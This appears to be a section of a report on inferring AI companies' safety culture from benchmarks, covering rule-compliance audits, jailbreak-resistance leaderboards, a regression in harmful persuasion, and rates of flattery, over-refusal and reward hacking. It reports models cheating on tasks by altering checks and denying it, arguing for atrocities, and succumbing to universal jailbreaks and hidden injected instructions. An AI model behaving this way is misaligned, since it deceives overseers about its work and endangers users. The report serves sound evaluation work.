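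OpenAI has since audited itself with more ordinary requests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested its models on 596 prompts that cover every section of the Model Spec dealing with text. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise is unsurprising because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest. That may be a coincidence, but a grader from another company would have removed the doubt. Still, OpenAI chose to publish the prompts and a result in which its newer models did no better than an older one.

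#### Some rulebooks are easier to follow

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found a more basic problem with comparing companies by their own rules. The two, who work for a company called Confidential Core AI, tested models against OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For each rule, they wrote four messages, ranging from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule.

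Two Claude models scored 12 to 13 points higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. Two Google models and one from Meta also scored 8 to 12 points higher on Anthropic's document, though neither company helped write it, so the Claude models' scores may not show that Anthropic keeps its word. Anthropic's rules are apparently just easier to follow. After Rhodes and Singer subtracted the average difference for the Google and Meta models, the Claude models had an advantage of 2.5 and 3.8 points on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4o had a disadvantage of 2.7 points on OpenAI's. None of these differs reliably from zero.

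This also weakens the comparison in SpecEval. Anthropic led OpenAI there by 5.7 points, less than the difference in difficulty that Rhodes and Singer measured, although the two audits used different versions of the documents. It weakens the invented example too, because developer A could have reached 90% by taking its rules more seriously or by writing easier ones. An assessor therefore has to test unrelated models on the same rules to find out how hard the rules are.

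The two companies' models differed more on absolute prohibitions. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's hard rules in none of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because it released that version of GPT-4o sixteen months before the edition of the Model Spec that the researchers used.

GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that edition, allows a fairer test. On the direct and high-pressure messages, it broke OpenAI's hard rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and about 22% and 23% for the two Claude models. All four faced the same rules, so their difficulty can't explain why GPT-5.5 did worse than the Claude models. But GPT-5.5 failed only about 26 of 82 tests and the Claude models 18 or 19, a gap that chance could easily produce.

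The grading adds more uncertainty. The main judge was a Claude model. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in almost the same order as it did, but the three disagreed about how often the models failed. On the answers that all three judged, GPT-4o's failure rate on OpenAI's hard rules was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. Rhodes and Singer also found that their method tended to drop the exceptions from a rule, which makes models seem to break it more often than they do.

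Rules may also conflict with each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. In scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated published rules 5 to 13 times as often. The study attributes this partly to contradictions and gaps in the rules. Developers are responsible for those flaws, but writing unclear rules is a different failing from ignoring a clear prohibition. Clear, absolute rules are therefore the best ones to test.

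#### Companies that promise little

A developer can do well on this measure by promising almost nothing. If its rules forbade only one prompt and its model refused that prompt, it would score 100%. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the ones they expect to break. The measure also can't be applied properly to a company that hasn't published a full specification of its models' behaviour, and Chan counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having done so.

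Assessors can deal with this by adding a common set of severe harms that every serious developer already forbids, such as making weapons that could kill large numbers of people or sexually abusing children. The should-refuse controls in RefusalBench are a small set like this. In the invented example, developer B might have refused all 100 prompts that both policies forbid and failed only on the extra rules it chose to adopt, which would make it the safer of the two on everything they agree about. But B might also have refused only 60 of those 100, and assessors can't tell which from the totals.

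The policy audits are weakest on these harms. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and 87 of them came from the two companies' own documents. Someone with permission to ask for that content, or a tester prepared to handle the answers carefully, has to test those rules separately.

### Resistance to attack on severe harms

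Most leading models now refuse an open request for help with a terrible crime, so plain requests no longer distinguish them well, but deliberate attacks do. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well four leading models withstood such attacks.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-designed attacks against each model. The requests concerned five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, so an attacker could reuse it. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

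| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates one of these results by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested. Under the technical definition, the attack had to work in only one area. The announcement puts the cost for hacking alone at $24.

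The $14,000 figure is a minimum that depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the cost as "above $14,200 and rising". If one in 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI would still have had a 37% chance of finding none. The gap between the two pairs of models is still far too large to be luck. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack, which suggests that neither company's result was a one-off.

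These results meet the rule's first condition well. All four companies say they don't want their models to help with weapons of mass destruction, and xAI runs filters specifically to prevent it. A permissive persona doesn't require a model that anyone can prompt into giving such help for very little money.

#### Choice, money or staff

FAR.AI thinks the gap reflects choices rather than technical limits. It argues that every weakness it found involves a known class of attack, and that other developers already use publicly described defences against these attacks. If so, the developers of Grok and Gemini could have known what to do but did not do enough.

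A rival explanation is that they lacked the money or staff. FAR.AI writes that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. Reading about a defence is much easier than running it reliably for millions of users, and a company that starts late may be working hard and still be behind. This would be a reasonable explanation for a small developer.

Limited resources are a poor explanation in Google's case, since it is among the richest companies in the world and has one of the largest AI research staffs. The explanation fits xAI a little better, since several of its senior people left in early 2026, but xAI could still pay for the computing power to train frontier models. How a company divides its resources between making a model more capable and making it safer is part of its safety culture. Figures for each company's spending and staff on safeguards would make this argument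 much stronger.

xAI's own progress points in the same direction. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was as weak as its predecessor or weaker. This suggests that xAI can strengthen an area once it decides to. It could also mean that a small team started with the most dangerous area and had not yet reached the others, which would be a sensible order.

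#### The price of strong defences

A product goal might explain part of the difference, because strong defences also block harmless requests. GPT-5.5, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks, refused far more of RefusalBench's benign biology prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Google may have decided that scientists shouldn't face such refusals.

That would justify answering ambiguous questions, but not plainly harmful ones. Google evidently wants Gemini to refuse harmful questions, since the model refused nearly all of RefusalBench's controls when they weren't disguised. FAR.AI's results suggest that this protection isn't very robust to attack. To be fair to both kinds of company, an assessor should compare resistance to attack among models with similar over-refusal rates.

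Results also depend on the kind of attack. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which made a large difference in Cisco's tests. Gemini 3 Pro failed about 18% of single-message attacks but 73% of adaptive ones. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and those of Anthropic's models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models on adaptive attacks, at about 8%. A ranking that stays similar across both kinds of test is much better evidence than one from a single test.

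Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests by an AI security company, suggests that newer models have narrowed the gap. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 59% of the time with Neon and 19% of the time with Astra. Gray Swan's method differs from FAR.AI's, so the figures don't measure how much Google improved its defences, but the difference between the companies here seems to be more one of degree.

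### A model that gets worse

Comparing a company's new model with its last one is another way to set product positioning aside. In the invented formula used earlier, a model's score was M = 0.4C − 0.6P + e, where C is culture, P is permissiveness and e is everything else. The change between two of a company's models is therefore

ΔM = 0.4ΔC − 0.6ΔP + Δe

If the company hasn't changed its positioning, ΔP is zero and permissiveness cancels out. A company would normally announce a policy change, as OpenAI did when it moved to safe completion. If a model gets worse in a way its developer never announced and had no reason to want, an assessor can set aside the product explanation.

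Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) appear to have found such a case in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Their test instructs a model to persuade someone of a statement and records whether it tries, regardless of whether it would succeed. Some statements are trivial, but others endorse mass murder, human trafficking or the sexual abuse of children. In their August 2025 tests, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics. Several models that would refuse to help with a crime were willing to argue for it.

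By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the attempt less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, tried on nearly all of these topics without a jailbreak, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because rates fell at OpenAI and Anthropic, it is unlikely that the test had become harder or that the problem was beyond current methods. It is also hard to imagine that Google hoped to attract customers with a chatbot that argues for child abuse.

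The size of the deterioration depends on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time with a low level of reasoning, but only about 25% of the time with a high one, below its predecessor's 35%. Customers may choose the low setting to get fast or cheap answers, which is a legitimate product goal. But the two rivals stayed near zero at every level of reasoning, so speed doesn't require this behavior. The wording of the instructions mattered less. When the team removed two sentences, including one that described the conversation as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

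Google disclosed in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier versions did, but said it had seen no evidence of greater success. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average effect on people's beliefs had roughly doubled, and that Google had tested too few people to tell whether the increase was real. Google deserves credit for measuring and publishing this, but it also released the model knowing that one measure had worsened, on evidence too weak to show that the change was harmless.

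Google's safety culture probably changed little between the two models, since cultures rarely change that fast. ΔC was therefore small, and most of the fall must have come from Δe, perhaps from a change in the training data. Kowal and colleagues also found that the rate had swung up and down across a year of Gemini Pro versions, with no overall trend, which suggests that nobody at Google was holding this behaviour steady from release to release. Whether the company noticed the fall before launch and what it did next are better evidence of its culture than the fall itself.

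Later evidence on whether Google has fixed this problem is indirect. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did better than Gemini 3 Pro on the same test. Gray Swan's headline results for Gemini 4 cover other behaviour, such as cheating, flattery and help with weapons, rather than this one.

### Dishonesty, flattery and cheating

Dishonesty is an attractive trait to measure because no developer advertises a model that lies, but testers use "dishonesty" to mean several things. A wrong answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, and how often a model makes such mistakes depends on how willing its developer is to let it guess.

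In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in hallucination tests, which limited their false statements but made them less useful. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 6 of the other 30 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong in 20% of the answers they give, but the first makes 6 false statements and the second makes 20. Two models could easily differ this way because one developer wants a cautious reference tool and the other wants a lively conversationalist, without either developer being less honest.

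The MASK benchmark largely avoids this problem, though role-play can distort its results, as xAI's change to its scoring of Grok shows. An assessor should therefore use the same version of the test for every company and leave out cases where the user has plainly asked for fiction.

Flattery is a harder case because it can be profitable. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well with the users who tried it, and a company that earns money from long conversations may be slow to discourage them. Gray Swan measures both flattery and dark patterns, which are manipulative tactics such as pressing a user to keep talking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another of Google's November models, scored 17.0% on flattery and 30.7% on dark patterns, where lower is better. A commercial interest in engagement could explain both scores. That doesn't excuse much if users come to harm, but it means that a fair comparison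 is with other consumer chatbots, and that the developer's own rules against flattery matter more than usual.

#### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking is a form of dishonesty with no such commercial appeal. An AI agent does it when it makes a task look finished without doing the work, for instance by altering the test meant to check its code. Customers pay for the work, so no product goal calls for this.

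Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 everyday scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

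Google's other models are a reason not to read this as a ranking of cultures. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Rates for Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight, even though they come from the same company with the same leaders. The Flash models are Google's fast, cheap line, and Gemini 3.8 is also a generation older, so the contrast may have more to do with the models' size or age than with anyone's attitude. Assessors should compare flagship models from the same few months, preferably several from each company.

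A low rate in one set of tasks may not carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Since every developer failed, that result is better evidence about the state of the technology than about any one company. Gray Swan's figures are more useful for judging companies because some had brought the rate close to zero.

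Google's models also did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent was reading. Such attacks succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. (Nvidia helped develop most of the tests in the tracker, which evidently did not spare its own model.) Google sells AI to businesses that would suffer from such attacks, which gives it a commercial reason to defend against them. A general verdict on a company needs more than one trait, because someone who looked only at this one would think Google the most careful developer, while someone who looked only at Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would think it one of the worst.

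### Repair and correction

How quickly a company fixes a fault in its model reflects its culture more directly than any score, because it measures the company's conduct rather than the model's. The fault itself may be bad luck, but the response time depends on who hears about the problem, whether they can interrupt other work, and whether anyone senior cares.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can generally fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in better reporting channels, but he also has experience of the problem. A company that discourages reports will receive few of them, and its record will look clean. An assessor should therefore measure repair time from the day someone demonstrated the jailbreak,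 and ask separately how easy it was to report.

FAR.AI privately gave the affected companies full transcripts of its successful attacks, so Google and xAI knew from July 2026 exactly what had gone wrong. FAR.AI plans to keep testing new models as they come out. If it uses new variations of the same attacks, the results should show whether the companies fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples they had seen.

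The faults being compared also have to be similarly serious, because a company that takes a month to fix a trivial trick may have its priorities right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates from 0 to 3 how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The added ability counts most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere poses little danger. The Forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. Even with a good scale, repair times are only comparable among models that companies host themselves.

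Self-interest is a weaker explanation when a company corrects a published mistake. Customers don't ask a company to announce that its earlier safety figures covered one language instead of six, as xAI did, or that it had overruled its own testers, as OpenAI did. Such admissions are most informative when the company found the error itself and the corrected result makes it look worse. Counting corrections would be misleading, though, because a company with none may have made no errors or may never have checked.

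Chan suggests that a useful account of a failure should cover how serious it was, how the company investigated, what it repaired and what it changed to prevent a repeat. He also recommends that developers describe their procedures in advance, because departing from them later without a good reason could be a sign of too little effort. This gives outsiders something to check that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. But companies describe their own procedures, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows them.

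### Do these traits really track culture?

The case for these traits still rests mostly on reasoning about what causes them. A direct check would be to ask staff at each company, in confidence, whether they can raise safety concerns and whether doing so makes any difference, then compare their answers with the models' results. SpecEval, BMMS and FAR.AI's two sets of tests compare models with documents or with one another, not with what staff say. Even a proper survey would be of limited help, because there are so few companies to compare.

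Until someone does that work, resistance to attack and speed of repair probably deserve the most weight. Both take continuing effort, and neither depends much on how frank or permissive a company wants its product to be. Policy-keeping is a good trait to measure, but current audits measure it only roughly. The table shows how an assessor might use each trait.

| Trait | Product goal that could explain a bad result | Comparison that removes the explanation | What remains |
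|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to stated policy | A permissive policy, which lowers the raw refusal rate | Each model against its developer's clear rules, adjusted for their difficulty, plus a common set of severe harms | Whether the company makes its models follow the rules it chose |
| Resistance to attack on severe harms | Fewer needless refusals for scientists and security workers | Models with similar over-refusal rates, on the same route and under several kinds of attack | Sustained work on defences, and the resources the company gives to it |
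| Deterioration between versions | An announced change of policy, or a faster and cheaper setting | Successive models at the same settings, alongside rivals' models from the same period | Whether the company tests for old faults and acts on what it finds |
| Dishonesty | Willingness to guess, or role-play | Contradictions of the model's own beliefs, under one scoring method and without requested fiction | Whether the company tolerates a model that misleads people |
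| Flattery | Longer conversations and happier users | Consumer chatbots with one another, and each with its developer's rules | How the company weighs engagement against users' interests |
| Cheating on tasks | None that is obvious, though cheaper models may cheat more | Flagship models of similar age, with several from each company | Attention to a fault that better developers have nearly removed |
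| Speed of repair | Published weights, which a developer can't recall | Faults of similar seriousness in hosted models, with a later retest | How fast a warning leads to action |
| Correction of published errors | None, although a company may want to avoid embarrassment | Errors the company found itself and that had flattered it | Willingness to report bad news |
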